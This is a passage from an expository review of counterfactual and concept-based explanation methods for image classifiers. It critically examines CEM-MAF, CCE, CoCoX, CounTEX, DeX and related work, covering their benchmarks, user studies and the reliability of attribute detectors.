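Luss and colleagues compared their pertinent positives with two established methods that highlight parts of an image. LIME hides random sets of patches, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses and ranks the patches by their weights in that model. Grad-CAM uses gradients inside the network to draw a heatmap of the regions that most increase the score of a class. For each method, the researchers counted the highlighted patches and checked whether the classifier still gave the original label when it received only those patches. The results for faces were:

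| | CEM-MAF | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, 2020 version | 16.0 | 75.1 | 17.6 |
| Prediction preserved, 2020 version | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Patches, 2021 version | 11.1 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| Prediction preserved, 2021 version | 100% | 56.8% | 32.6% |

Every percentage of this kind in the 2020 version is a multiple of ten, which suggests a sample of about ten images per dataset. The 2021 figures come from at least 100 images per dataset, so they are more reliable.

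CEM-MAF's 100% is true "by definition", as Luss and colleagues put it, because the method keeps restoring patches until the classifier returns the original label. LIME and Grad-CAM rank regions by their influence, so the regions they highlight may not be enough to preserve the label. A fairer test would restore each method's patches in order until the original label came back, then compare how many patches each one needed. The gap in scores also depends on the images. On skin lesions in the 2021 version, LIME preserved the prediction in 98.9% of cases and Grad-CAM in 97.4%, though LIME used about three times as many patches as CEM-MAF and Grad-CAM nearly seven times as many.

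Another of their measures, whose result is not guaranteed, checks whether the classifier's confidence rises as patches are added in the order a method recommends. A perfect ranking scores −1. On faces in the 2021 version, CEM-MAF scored −0.57, LIME −0.41 and Grad-CAM 0.11. CEM-MAF therefore does seem to rank patches better, though its lead over LIME is smaller than the preservation rates suggest.

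Some of the pertinent positives for faces contained only two patches. Luss and colleagues see these as a warning sign, since a classifier that needs so little of a face may not be working sensibly. But a face reduced to two patches is unlike anything in the training data, so its label may be weak evidence of how the classifier treats whole faces.

### The user study

Luss and colleagues recruited 200 people with jobs in information technology through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and split them evenly between two surveys of 24 trials each. In each trial, participants saw a face, the classifier's label and one explanation, and rated its usefulness on a five-point scale. They then saw a second explanation from a different method and rated how much it added. The first survey compared CEM-MAF, LIME and Grad-CAM. The second presented pertinent positives and pertinent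 negatives as separate explanations.

CEM-MAF was rated slightly more useful than Grad-CAM. In the second survey, this advantage seemed to come mainly from the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. According to the 2021 version, the difference between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0018 for the first rating and 0.0006 for the second).

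The advantage of pertinent negatives may come mostly from the words that name the change, and little from contrast. The other explanations are highlighted pictures, which participants had to interpret for themselves. Luss and colleagues think pertinent negatives were useful because they state the change directly. To make the comparison even, the researchers also limited LIME to the number of patches in the pertinent positive. Participants tended to find pictures with few patches less useful, so LIME might have done better with its usual number.

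The study collected participants' ratings but did not test whether they could predict what the classifier would do. The task would not have revealed whether an explanation that seemed useful was wrong. Luss and colleagues considered a prediction task but rejected it because they expected it to favour methods that show more of the image. They also decided against asking participants to label the faces, because people can recognise a smile without help.

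In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked participants to predict a scene classifier's output, using explanations that listed concepts and their weights. Participants were right 64.8% of the time with eight-concept explanations and 60.0% with example images. Individual results varied so much that the researchers saw little or no advantage for the concept explanations. These explanations were not counterfactual, so the result does not apply directly to CEM-MAF, but it is a reason not to treat high ratings as evidence of understanding.

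### What the "oval face" detector measures

CEM-MAF's explanations depend on the accuracy of its attribute detectors. "Added oval face" means that the oval-face detector's score went up, which is useful to a reader only if the score tracks what people mean by an oval face. Luss and colleagues tested each detector on 1,000 images, and the one for oval faces was right on only 63.7% of them. "Oval face" still appears in several of their explanations, including one for a young woman relabelled as old and another, which also lists makeup, for an unsmiling woman relabelled as smiling.

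Some of the trouble comes from the labels. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA photographs. The two labellers disagreed on "oval face" for 466 photographs, which is close to what coin tosses would produce, and on "male" for only 23. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA. In 535 of them, one copy was labelled oval and the other was not.

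Raw accuracy can also be misleading when an attribute is uncommon. Only 24% of the duplicate faces have the label "oval face", so a detector that always answered "no" would match the labels 76% of the time. The following table repeats this calculation for some of the other attributes:

| Attribute | Accuracy of the detector | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Disagreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
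| Oval face | 63.7% | 76.1% | 47% |
| Narrow eyes | 78.8% | 88.2% | 39% |
| Brown hair | 76.3% | 79.3% | 28% |
| Grey hair | 93.5% | 94.7% | 4% |
| High cheekbones | 84.5% | 53.2% | 51% |
| Heavy makeup | 87.9% | 60.5% | 18% |
| Bangs | 93.0% | 84.5% | 15% |

The first four detectors do worse than always answering "no" would. This comparison is rough, because Luss and colleagues do not state how common each attribute was in their test images. If half of those faces were oval, 63.7% would be better than chance, though still poor. The detectors for makeup and bangs are much better, so the explanation for the old smiling woman uses two fairly reliable attributes and a doubtful one, brown hair.

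The two people agreed on "high cheekbones" no more often than they would by chance, yet the detector matches CelebA's labels 84.5% of the time, so it must be responding to something visible. That may well be the smile itself, since smiling raises the cheeks. If so, saying that a man would be classified as smiling if he had higher cheekbones is close to the circular explanation that Luss and colleagues wanted to avoid.

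Unreliable detectors are also a problem for other concept-based explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple detectors for the concepts used by several such methods and found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. For example, one explanation of the class "bathroom" referred to toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network probably does not recognise bathrooms by their bathtubs if bathtubs are harder to recognise. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. Luss and colleagues left the effect of detector errors to future work and suggested training the detectors jointly with the search for explanations.

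### Removal and tuning

In another example, the classifier's label changes from a young woman to a young man, neither of them smiling. The explanation is that the new image has a single hair colour and no bangs. The method was meant to allow only additions, so bangs should not have disappeared. Luss and colleagues explain that the objective penalises removal but does not forbid it. ("Single hair colour" is not one of the 11 attributes either, so someone presumably interpreted the detectors' scores to arrive at that phrase.)

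The weights make removing an attribute easier than described above. For faces, the 2021 version sets both γ and β to 100. If the score for bangs falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the first term of the objective grows by 100 × 0.6 = 60, but the second term shrinks by 60 because the image now has less of the attribute, so the two changes cancel out. Raising a score by 0.6 leaves the first term unchanged and adds 60 to the second. These weights therefore penalize adding attributes but not removing them, which is the opposite of what the method is supposed to do. Setting γ well above β would fix this, and the 2021 version does so for skin lesions, where β is 1.

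Choosing the weights is laborious. The best value of β in the 2021 version ranges from 0.01 for clothes to 100 for faces, and in the earlier version some face examples required experiments with β set to 0. The weight c needs a separate search of nine rounds with 1,000 steps each, so a single pertinent negative can take 9,000 steps. Luss and colleagues reply that a user would tune the other settings once and could then explain any number of images.

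In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) compared CEM-MAF with their own method and found CEM-MAF difficult and resource-intensive to tune. They also warn that its search does not always give the same solution, because the objective can have several local minima.

Their main test used computer-drawn flowers whose class depended on rules about petal length, colour and similar properties, so the correct explanation was known. They measured how well each method's explanation matched the nearest rule, where 1 is a perfect match. Over 50 images, CEM-MAF averaged 0.458, a variant of LIME 0.570 and their own method 0.858. In a second test, on a classifier that picked out smiling women in CelebA, CEM-MAF got the influence of the attribute "male" wrong.

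These results count against CEM-MAF, but the set-up put it at a disadvantage. Vlassopoulos and colleagues also gave both attribute terms a weight of 100, so removing an attribute carried no penalty. They set the margin κ to 5 but computed the loss from probabilities, which cannot differ by more than 1. The search therefore never reached the margin and kept optimizing for more certainty instead of stopping near the decision boundary, the part of the classifier that the flower test examined.

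## Explaining a classifier's mistake with concept directions

Luss and colleagues measured attributes with networks separate from the classifier. Other methods look for concepts in the classifier's embedding, the list of numbers that represents an input at one of the network's internal layers. They change the embedding so that it contains more or less of a concept, then let the remaining layers compute a new output. This requires access to those layers, but the explanation is based on the classifier's own response.

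### Learning a direction for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept vector, a direction in a network's embedding space along which a concept becomes stronger. To learn a vector for stripes, a researcher collects photographs with and without stripes, runs them through the network and records the embeddings. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. About 100 images of each kind are usually enough, and Kim and colleagues got sensible results for one class with only 30 pictures per concept. (Researchers can also derive concept vectors from text.)

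The linear classifier gives every image a concept score,

d = c · e + φ

where e is the image's embedding, c is the concept vector scaled to length 1, and φ is a constant. The score is positive on the striped side of the boundary and grows with distance from it.

Kim and colleagues used these vectors to study whole classes. They calculated whether moving each zebra photograph's embedding very slightly along the stripes vector would raise the "zebra" output, then reported the share of photographs for which it would. Any random set of images also produces a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random counterexamples and discarded concepts that gave inconsistent results. They also tested the method on networks trained on photographs with captions such as "cab" written into them. The method's importance scores for the picture and the caption closely matched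 how accurately each network classified photographs without captions.

A vector that separates the examples well may still point in a slightly wrong direction. In simulations, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that the vector tilts to cancel out unrelated variation in the embeddings. This does little harm if the vector is only used to detect stripes, but moving an embedding along the tilted vector also changes things other than stripes. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that vectors for one concept can give conflicting results at different layers, overlap with other concepts, and depend on where in the image the concept appears.

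### Searching for the concepts that would correct a mistake

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) uses concept vectors in a search method called conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE). CCE starts from an image that the network has misclassified and looks for a small change in concepts that would lead to the correct label, which the user has to supply.

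Abid and colleagues first built a concept bank. They collected examples of 170 concepts, including objects (mirror), settings (snow), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blurriness). They learned a vector for each and kept the 168 whose linear classifiers were right on at least 70% of held-out images. The bank has to be built once per network, and each explanation then takes less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor.

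Some concepts vary much more than others in the embedding, so the method rescales each vector to c̃ᵢ = dᵢᵐᵃˣ cᵢ, where dᵢᵐᵃˣ is the highest score for concept i among the training examples. Adding one unit of redness therefore means adding the largest amount of redness seen in those examples. The search solves

min over w:  CE(y, t(e + Σᵢ wᵢc̃ᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂  subject to  wᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ wᵢ ≤ wᵢᵐᵃˣ

Here wᵢ is the number of units of concept i to add (or remove, if negative), t is the part of the network after the embedding, and y is the correct class. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to y. It is about 3.0 when that probability is 5% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. The L1 penalty, weighted by α, keeps the explanation sparse, and the L2 penalty, weighted by β, discourages large changes overall.

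Abid and colleagues call the limits on w "validity" constraints, but the limits concern plausibility, so "realism bounds" is a clearer name. With the default settings, the upper bound is 0 if the concept is already present (dᵢ > 0), because adding water to a picture of a lake explains nothing. Otherwise it is

wᵢᵐᵃˣ = (dᵢᵐᵃˣ − dᵢ) / dᵢᵐᵃˣ

This follows from the scaling, since adding wᵢ units raises the concept's score from dᵢ to dᵢ + wᵢdᵢᵐᵃˣ, and the upper bound keeps that score from exceeding the highest one in the examples. The lower bound likewise prevents removing a concept that is absent, and keeps the score of a concept that is present from falling below the lowest one, dᵢᵐⁱⁿ. By the same reasoning, the lower bound should be (dᵢᵐⁱⁿ − dᵢ) / dᵢᵐᵃˣ. The paper divides by dᵢᵐⁱⁿ instead, presumably a misprint, because that would make the lower bound positive when dᵢᵐⁱⁿ is negative.

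The search uses projected gradient descent. It takes a small step that lowers the total, moves any wᵢ outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeats until the values settle. The output is a list of concept scores. In their conference slides, Abid and colleagues show an image of a zebra that a network labelled "African crocodile" with 78% probability. CCE returned scores of 0.43 for "field" and −0.79 for "water". Abid and colleagues suggest training on zebra images from more varied environments.

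### A zebra mistaken for a hunting dog

Suppose a network labels a faintly striped zebra "hunting dog" because the score for that class is 1.2 higher than the score for "zebra". Adding one unit of stripes would raise the zebra score by 2.0 relative to the hunting dog score, and adding one unit of greenness would raise it by 0.3. Closing the gap would therefore take 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6 units of stripes or 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 units of greenness.

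If the image scores −1 for both stripes and greenness, and the highest score among the examples is 2 for each, both upper bounds are (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. The search can therefore add 0.6 units of stripes but not 4 units of greenness. Combining the two would not make the total change smaller, since each unit of greenness reduces the stripes needed by only 0.15 units. The smallest change is 0.6 units of stripes, so the explanation is that the network would have recognised the zebra if its stripes had been clearer.

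CCE would choose the same concept but give it a larger score, because its loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, even after the label has changed. With only these two classes and the paper's default weights (α = 0.1, β = 0.01), the penalties would not balance that gain until about 2.0 units of stripes, so the search would stop at the bound of 1.5. The scores therefore indicate which concepts matter but do not measure the distance to the decision boundary.

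The effects in this example add up exactly because only one linear layer follows the embedding, as in most of the paper's experiments. With only that layer, the objective also has no misleading local minima, which were a weakness of the search through a generator's codes.

### Fault-lines

Abid and colleagues compared CCE with CoCoX, an earlier concept-based method that Akula, Wang and Zhu published in 2020. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes CoCoX's explanations, called fault-lines. A fault-line is a minimal set of concepts to add or remove so that a network changes its label to another class chosen in advance. For example, adding stripes changes the label from dog to thylacine (an extinct striped marsupial), and removing bumps changes it from toad to frog. Changing the label from goat to sheep involves adding wool and removing the beard and horns.

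CoCoX finds its own concepts by selecting the image regions that most influence the network and grouping similar regions into clusters. It then uses concept vectors to determine which clusters matter for which class. To search for a counterfactual, it modifies the network's internal activations, with penalties that keep the number of concepts small. It does not produce a realistic image of the result.

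Akula and colleagues tested whether fault-lines help people predict a network's output, which Luss and colleagues had not done. Participants without a background in the field studied 25 images with explanations, then predicted the network's labels for eight new images without any. They were right 69.1% of the time after seeing fault-lines, 51.0% after the pixel-based explanations of Dhurandhar and colleagues, and 21.4% after no explanations. Correct predictions are better evidence of understanding than usefulness ratings, but each group had only 12 people. Akula and colleagues also removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand, so the 69.1% figure is for curated fault-lines.

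### A test with planted correlations

An explanation of a mistake is hard to check when nobody knows the true cause. Abid and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks to make mistakes for a known reason. Each network learned to classify cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants using 750 images, in which one class always appeared with the same additional concept. In one training set, for example, every dog was photographed with snow. This created a spurious correlation, a link in the training data that a model relies on although it does not define the class. The network trained on these images recognised 76% of dogs with snow but only 12% of dogs without it.

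For each network, they ran CCE on 50 misclassified images that lacked the companion and checked whether the companion was among the top three concepts. They also ran CCE on a control network trained without a planted correlation. The one-concept version in the table tries each concept separately and ranks them by how much each raises the probability of the correct class.

| Method | True cause in the top three | Typical rank of the true cause |
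|---|---|---|
| CCE | 95% | 1.9 |
| One-concept version | 91% | 2.0 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.6 |
| CCE on the control network | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.7 |

The large gap between the planted and control networks shows that CCE responds to what a network has learned, rather than just listing what is missing from the picture. But the control results are uneven. The separate results average 7% (not the 4% in the paper's summary), yet CCE put "water" in the top three for 66% of the bird images and "horse" for 50% of the dog images in one scenario, although nobody had planted those links. The control network may have picked up natural associations, or the concept vectors may overlap with the animals themselves.

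Searching over all the concepts together, as CCE does, brings little benefit over testing them one at a time. CCE did better in six scenarios, the one-at-a-time version did better in seven, and they tied in the other seven. Most of the difference in their averages comes from one scenario, dogs with chairs, where CCE scored 98% and the one-at-a-time version scored 36%.

The comparison with CoCoX is weak evidence against that method because Abid and colleagues tested their own version of it. They found no usable code or settings for the original, and their version uses a different optimiser and omits the step that assigns concepts to classes.

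The test also suits CCE because Abid and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on ImageNet. The embedding stayed the same, so the planted correlation could only be in that layer's weights. A correlation that had also changed the earlier layers might be harder to find. However, CCE still found the companion in most scenarios even when only about 20% of the class's training images contained it.

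Abid and colleagues counted the top three concepts because the first one or two were sometimes related concepts, such as "muzzle" or "dog" for the network that associated dogs with snow. This test is more lenient than it sounds, because they already knew to look for snow. A user investigating a real mistake would have to decide which of the three was the cause.

Abid and colleagues also tested the realism bounds on a network trained with half of its dog images showing water and half showing beds. The one-concept version suggested adding water to a picture that already contained it, and the bounds lowered the score for water. To test the effect of image quality, they gradually turned 25 photographs of green apples grey. As the network became less likely to recognise the apples, the CCE score for greenness rose.

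### Skin conditions and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to a network that sorts photographs of skin into 114 conditions. They added eight concepts to the bank, including dark skin, skin hair and several kinds of blur. The training data for one condition, allergic contact dermatitis, contained 259 images of the lightest skin types and only 24 of the darkest. For 23 of 24 misclassified images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the most negative scores. This means the network would have been more likely to diagnose those images correctly if the skin had been lighter.

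To a developer, this suggests a gap in the training data. A heatmap is unlikely to reveal it, since skin colour covers most of the picture. Abid and colleagues tried one on two of these images, and it did not show the problem.

The result of 23 out of 24 is less conclusive than it looks. The network was right on only 20% of all images, so it made many mistakes that had nothing to do with dark skin. Abid and colleagues do not report how often the concept ranked as highly for a condition with balanced training data. The realism bounds also allow a negative score only for a concept that is present, which leaves fewer concepts that could outrank dark skin. The paper also describes randomly setting aside 20% of the images for testing. If 24 dark-skin images of this condition went into training, only about six should be left for testing, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

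The chest X-ray test used a network trained on one hospital's frontal images to detect a collapsed lung. Abid and colleagues gave it images from another hospital that also took X-rays from the side. They selected 150 side views that the network got wrong, and "lateral view" had the most negative score for all 150. A cardiologist would expect this of a network that had never seen a side view. However, the paper lists only six clinical concepts for this test, among them sex, age under 24 and two other medical conditions. If these made up the whole bank, the test compared "lateral view" with few alternatives.

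### When the scores mislead

CCE outputs scores, not an image, so a user can't look at the proposed change and judge whether it makes sense. The shifted embedding may not match any real photograph, so Freiesleben's warning about unfamiliar inputs also applies.

The realism bounds only partly prevent this, because they limit each concept separately. Suppose the vectors for "sofa" and "bed" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the same maximum score. Adding one unit of sofa then also raises the bed score by half its maximum. The method calculates the bound for "bed" from the original image, so the bound does not account for this increase. Adding both concepts up to their limits could therefore produce an embedding with more "bed" than any of the examples.

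The bank may also lack the concept that matters. Abid and colleagues repeated the planted-correlation test after deleting the true cause from the bank. The following are the top five concepts for some of the scenarios:

| Planted link | Top concepts when the true cause is missing |
|---|---|
| Dogs with beds | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dogs with cars | Bus, headlight, motorbike, fence, coach |
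| Dogs with snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Cats with mirrors | Inside arm, headlight, door frame, countertop, bathtub |

Abid and colleagues regard such lists as useful hints. "Bedclothes" and "headboard" point to beds, but someone who did not know about the snow would have trouble guessing it from "mountain, car, dog". CCE also does not indicate when a concept is missing from the bank, since it always returns the best answer the bank contains.

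The same thing happened with the skin photographs, where CCE sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues think these concept vectors resemble skin textures for which the bank has no concept, and say users can easily discard such explanations. But users who discard whatever looks absurd may keep only the explanations they already expected.

### Extracting concepts automatically

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues objected in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) that hand-labelled concepts limit discovery, because people can only test ideas they have already had. Their method, ACE, cuts images of a class into segments of three sizes, runs each segment through the network and groups those with similar embeddings. It removes segments that fit their group poorly, treats each remaining group as a concept, and measures its importance with Kim and colleagues' method.

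For the class "basketball", ACE ranked the players' jerseys as more important than the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected. In a separate test, 30 people picked the odd one out of six images correctly 99% of the time for extracted concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones. Naming the concepts was harder, and on average only 56% of participants used the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it. Automatic extraction reduces the risk of leaving a concept out, but somebody still has to work out what each group of segments means.

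### Why one class rather than another

Recent studies have used automatically extracted concepts to explain why a network chose class A rather than class B. Most do not search for a change that would alter the decision, so their explanations are contrastive but not counterfactual.

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) explains why a network labelled an image "teapot" and not "vase". The method treats each of 512 internal units as a concept. It finds the vase image with the most similar embedding and traces each image's classification back to the units that contributed to it. The explanation lists the units that were relevant to only one of the two images. A researcher can then try to name these units, for example as "spout" or "handle".

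These lists are long. When units were grouped by relevance, with each group making up a quarter of the total, the median was about 17 concepts for the most relevant group and about 100 for the least relevant. Turning an image upside down changed the length significantly only for the least relevant group, but a 10-degree rotation affected the other three. Random noise affected all four, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the explanations became longer or shorter. The study measured only length, so it does not show whether the concepts stayed the same, or whether changing them would have changed the prediction from teapot to vase.

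Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measure how each concept affects the choice between two classes. Their method breaks the embeddings of one class into ten concepts, using a technique (non-negative matrix factorisation) that approximates each embedding as a sum of concept vectors with weights of zero or more. It then divides the margin

M = score of class A − score of class B

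among the concepts. To do this, it gradually increases the concepts from zero to their actual strengths and adds up each one's effect on the margin. If only a linear layer follows the embedding, a concept's contribution is simply its strength multiplied by its effect on the margin per unit.

For example, suppose a concept has a strength of 3 in a picture of a beagle, and each unit raises the beagle score by 0.5 and the English foxhound score by 0.7. The concept adds 1.5 to the beagle score, so an ordinary explanation would count it as evidence for "beagle". But it also adds 2.1 to the foxhound score, so it lowers the beagle's margin over the foxhound by 0.6. Visser and colleagues found a beagle concept of this kind in a real network. Another concept was important for recognising beagles in general but did much less to separate them from foxhounds.

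Visser and colleagues tested the method on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes by removing the two top-ranked concepts from the embeddings. Removing them moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing two random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary ranking for a single class was clearest for concepts that favoured class B. They caution that breaking up the embeddings loses information, so the order and direction of the contributions are more trustworthy than their exact size.

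A further test, with 12 target classes, compared how changing the top concepts affected the chosen pair with how it affected a broader distinction, such as dogs versus everything else. For beagles and foxhounds, the changes also strongly affected the broader distinction, which suggests that the concepts largely represent being a dog. The concepts were more specific to the pair when the two classes were less alike. The method is therefore least specific for similar breeds, which the network is also most likely to confuse.

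Visser and colleagues extract a separate set of concepts for each class, so similar concepts appear under each class with nothing to connect them. They suggest using one shared set in future. *FaCT* (2025) uses a shared set for a network that confuses basketball with volleyball, and finds that balls, jerseys and limbs count towards both classes.

Extracted concepts can also produce real counterfactuals. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) removes and adds concepts. In an example from the second paper, a network labels a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing one concept from parts of the embedding leaves the label unchanged, but then adding another concept changes it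 to "runway" with 57% confidence. A different pair of changes leads to "apartment building" with only 22% confidence.

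## Describing the concepts in words instead of labelled images

CCE needs photographs with and without each concept, and collecting them for a bank of 170 concepts is a lot of work. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, found that the choice of photographs also changes the explanation. They twice drew 30 images at random from the collections behind CCE and learned a concept vector from each draw. The two vectors for "stripe" had a cosine similarity of 0.73, an angle of about 43 degrees. Many other concepts had the same problem, and CCE ranked the concepts very differently from one draw to the next. Larger sets would probably give more consistent results.

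Photographs of a concept also tend to share other features. Most pictures of grass are green and many pictures of green things contain grass, so a vector learned for either concept partly represents the other. In one example, when CCE was used to explain what would change a classifier's label from "Granny Smith" (a green apple) to "strawberry", it gave "grass" a large negative score, although the picture contained no grass. CounTEX, a method proposed by Kim, Oh and colleagues, picked out "green" from the same list of concepts. It needs no example photographs because it derives each concept's direction from a few words of text.

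### A shared space for images and captions

CounTEX relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. *Cross the Gap* (2025) describes how CLIP is trained on batches of N images with their captions. Each batch contains N correct pairings and N² − N wrong ones. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones, so a photograph of a zebra ends up closer to "a photo of a zebra" than to "a photo of a car".

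CounTEX obtains the concept vector for stripes by subtracting one caption's embedding from another's:

v = T("A photo of striped object") − T("A photo of object")

CounTEX encodes two captions with CLIP's text network T, one that mentions stripes and one that doesn't, then subtracts one encoding from the other and scales the result v to length 1. The subtraction cancels whatever the captions share, which should leave only the stripes. The wording depends on the kind of concept, so a material uses "A photo of object made of …" and a scene uses "A photo of object on …".

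Subtracting one caption's embedding from another's also helps with the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings in their shared space. Adding a single caption's embedding to an image's would also add the offset between the two regions, whereas the difference between two captions largely cancels it. But CLIP's training only compares images with captions, and *Cross the Gap* points out that two captions can be equally similar to an image without being similar to each other. The training therefore does not guarantee that the difference between two captions matches the difference between two images.

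### How CounTEX searches

Most image classifiers have their own embedding space, in which CLIP's directions mean nothing. CounTEX therefore maps the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space, changes it there and maps the result back. If e is the classifier's embedding, P the map into CLIP's space, Q the map back and t the rest of the classifier, the new output is

t(Q(P(e) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ))

where wᵢ is the weight of concept i, as in CCE.

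P and Q are small neural networks. To train them, Kim, Oh and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through both the classifier and CLIP, which gives two embeddings of every image. P learns to predict CLIP's embedding from the classifier's, and Q learns the reverse, so the photographs need no labels. A final round of training also penalises ‖Q(P(e)) − e‖², the squared distance between a classifier embedding e and the result of applying P and then Q to it.

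The search then solves

min over w:  CE(y, t(Q(P(e) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ))) + α(‖w‖₁ + ‖w‖₂) + β · MSE(P(e), P(e) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ)

The first two terms have the same purpose as in CCE, and y is any target class the user chooses. The last term is the mean squared difference between the CLIP embedding before and after the change, which keeps the change small. Unlike CCE, CounTEX stops as soon as the label changes, so it should overshoot the decision boundary less. It has no equivalent of CCE's realism bounds, however, and can propose adding a concept that the picture already contains. (The paper gives a step size of 10⁻¹⁰ for the search. This is presumably a misprint, because steps that small would hardly move the weights, and two later groups used 10⁻².)

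A positive weight means that adding the concept would help reach the target class, and a negative weight means that the concept favours the current label. For a polar bear with "grizzly bear" as the target, the three highest weights went to "brown", "campsite" and "monastery", and the three lowest to "white", "snow" and "iceberg". The colours and the snow make sense. "Monastery" has no obvious connection with grizzly bears, and it is impossible to tell from the weights alone whether the classifier or CLIP caused it.

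### Tests on animals and birds

Kim, Oh and colleagues compared CounTEX with CCE on two datasets that list the attributes of each class, one with 50 kinds of animal and one with 200 kinds of bird. If the image shows a zebra and the target class is "polar bear", a good explanation should rank the attributes that only polar bears have above those that only zebras have. The score is the chance that a random attribute from the first group outranks a random one from the second, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

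| Classifier | CCE, animals | CounTEX, animals | CCE, birds | CounTEX, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP's embeddings | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CounTEX did better than CCE every time. Its scores were highest for the first classifier, which already works in CLIP's space and needs no maps. CCE's scores were also lower for the other two classifiers, so the maps may not account for all of CounTEX's drop.

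This test's weakness is that the attribute lists describe animals, not classifiers. CLIP has learned from captions that zebras are striped, so a method that used CLIP and ignored the classifier could also score well. If a classifier told two species apart by an incidental feature of the training photographs, the correct explanation would score badly.

Kim, Oh and colleagues also reworded the caption templates, for example by replacing "containing" with "having", and the ranking of the concepts hardly changed. CCE's rankings varied far more between different samples of photographs, but replacing the photographs is a bigger change than rewording a template.

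Their best evidence is a single picture of a hippopotamus that a classifier had labelled "rhinoceros". CounTEX's main suggestions were to add "water" and remove "field". The researchers used an image editor to put water behind the animal, and the classifier then labelled it "hippopotamus". Most of the rhinoceroses in the training data stood in fields, while hippopotamuses often appeared with water. Because the classifier responded to an actual picture, the result does not depend on a text-derived direction. But it does not test the maps, because this classifier was the linear layer on CLIP's embeddings.

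### Explaining why an image is private

CounTEX searches a fixed list of concepts, many of which have nothing to do with the picture. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) introduces DeX (Decompose and Explain), which takes its concepts from the picture itself. DeX explains why a classifier labelled an image "private" rather than "public". The classifier is a linear layer on embeddings from OmniBind, which places images and text in one space, so DeX needs no maps between embedding spaces.

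A vision-language model describes the image in detail, and a language model reduces the description to short tags. DeX forms every combination of up to three tags. Seven tags, for example, give 7 + 21 + 35 = 63 combinations. For each combination, DeX computes a direction from two captions, as CounTEX does, and subtracts it from the image's embedding. The combination is a valid counterfactual if the label changes to "public". One valid combination for a photograph of a driving licence was "license, woman, issuing agency". DeX discards a combination if another is at least as good on both confidence in the new label and similarity to the original embedding, and better on at least one. It returns the three remaining combinations that differ most in meaning.

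This method treats an image's embedding as roughly the sum of its concepts' embeddings. To check the assumption on text, Baia and Cavallaro compared the embedding of two concepts written together with the sum of their separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity over 1,000 random pairs was 0.61, compared with 0.35 between synonyms of "car", so the assumption holds only approximately. Subtracting "baby" from an image made it less similar to "one year old" but left its similarity to unrelated concepts mostly unchanged.

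Every direction has length 1, so DeX tests one fixed step size and does not search for the smallest step that works. The changed embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.64 to the originals, an angle of roughly 50 degrees, which is a large change.

Baia and Cavallaro tested DeX on the PrivacyAlert and VISPR datasets. DeX found a valid counterfactual for 99.4% of the correctly classified private images in PrivacyAlert and 92% of those in VISPR. CounTEX could reach 100% on both, but often changed more than 50 concepts at once. A separate image tagger confirmed 75% to 77% of DeX's tags, but only 35% (PrivacyAlert) and 15% (VISPR) of CounTEX's top three concepts. DeX has a built-in advantage on this measure because its tags come from the image. CounTEX's code was not public, so Baia and Cavallaro wrote their own version and chose its list of concepts.

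They also tried random noise in place of concepts. When they made 200 random changes to each image, at least one change produced a "public" label with confidence of 0.7 or more for 3% of PrivacyAlert images and 26% of VISPR images. Some VISPR labels therefore change easily, and DeX has dozens of chances to change each one. Subtracting concepts unrelated to the image would have been a closer control than noise.

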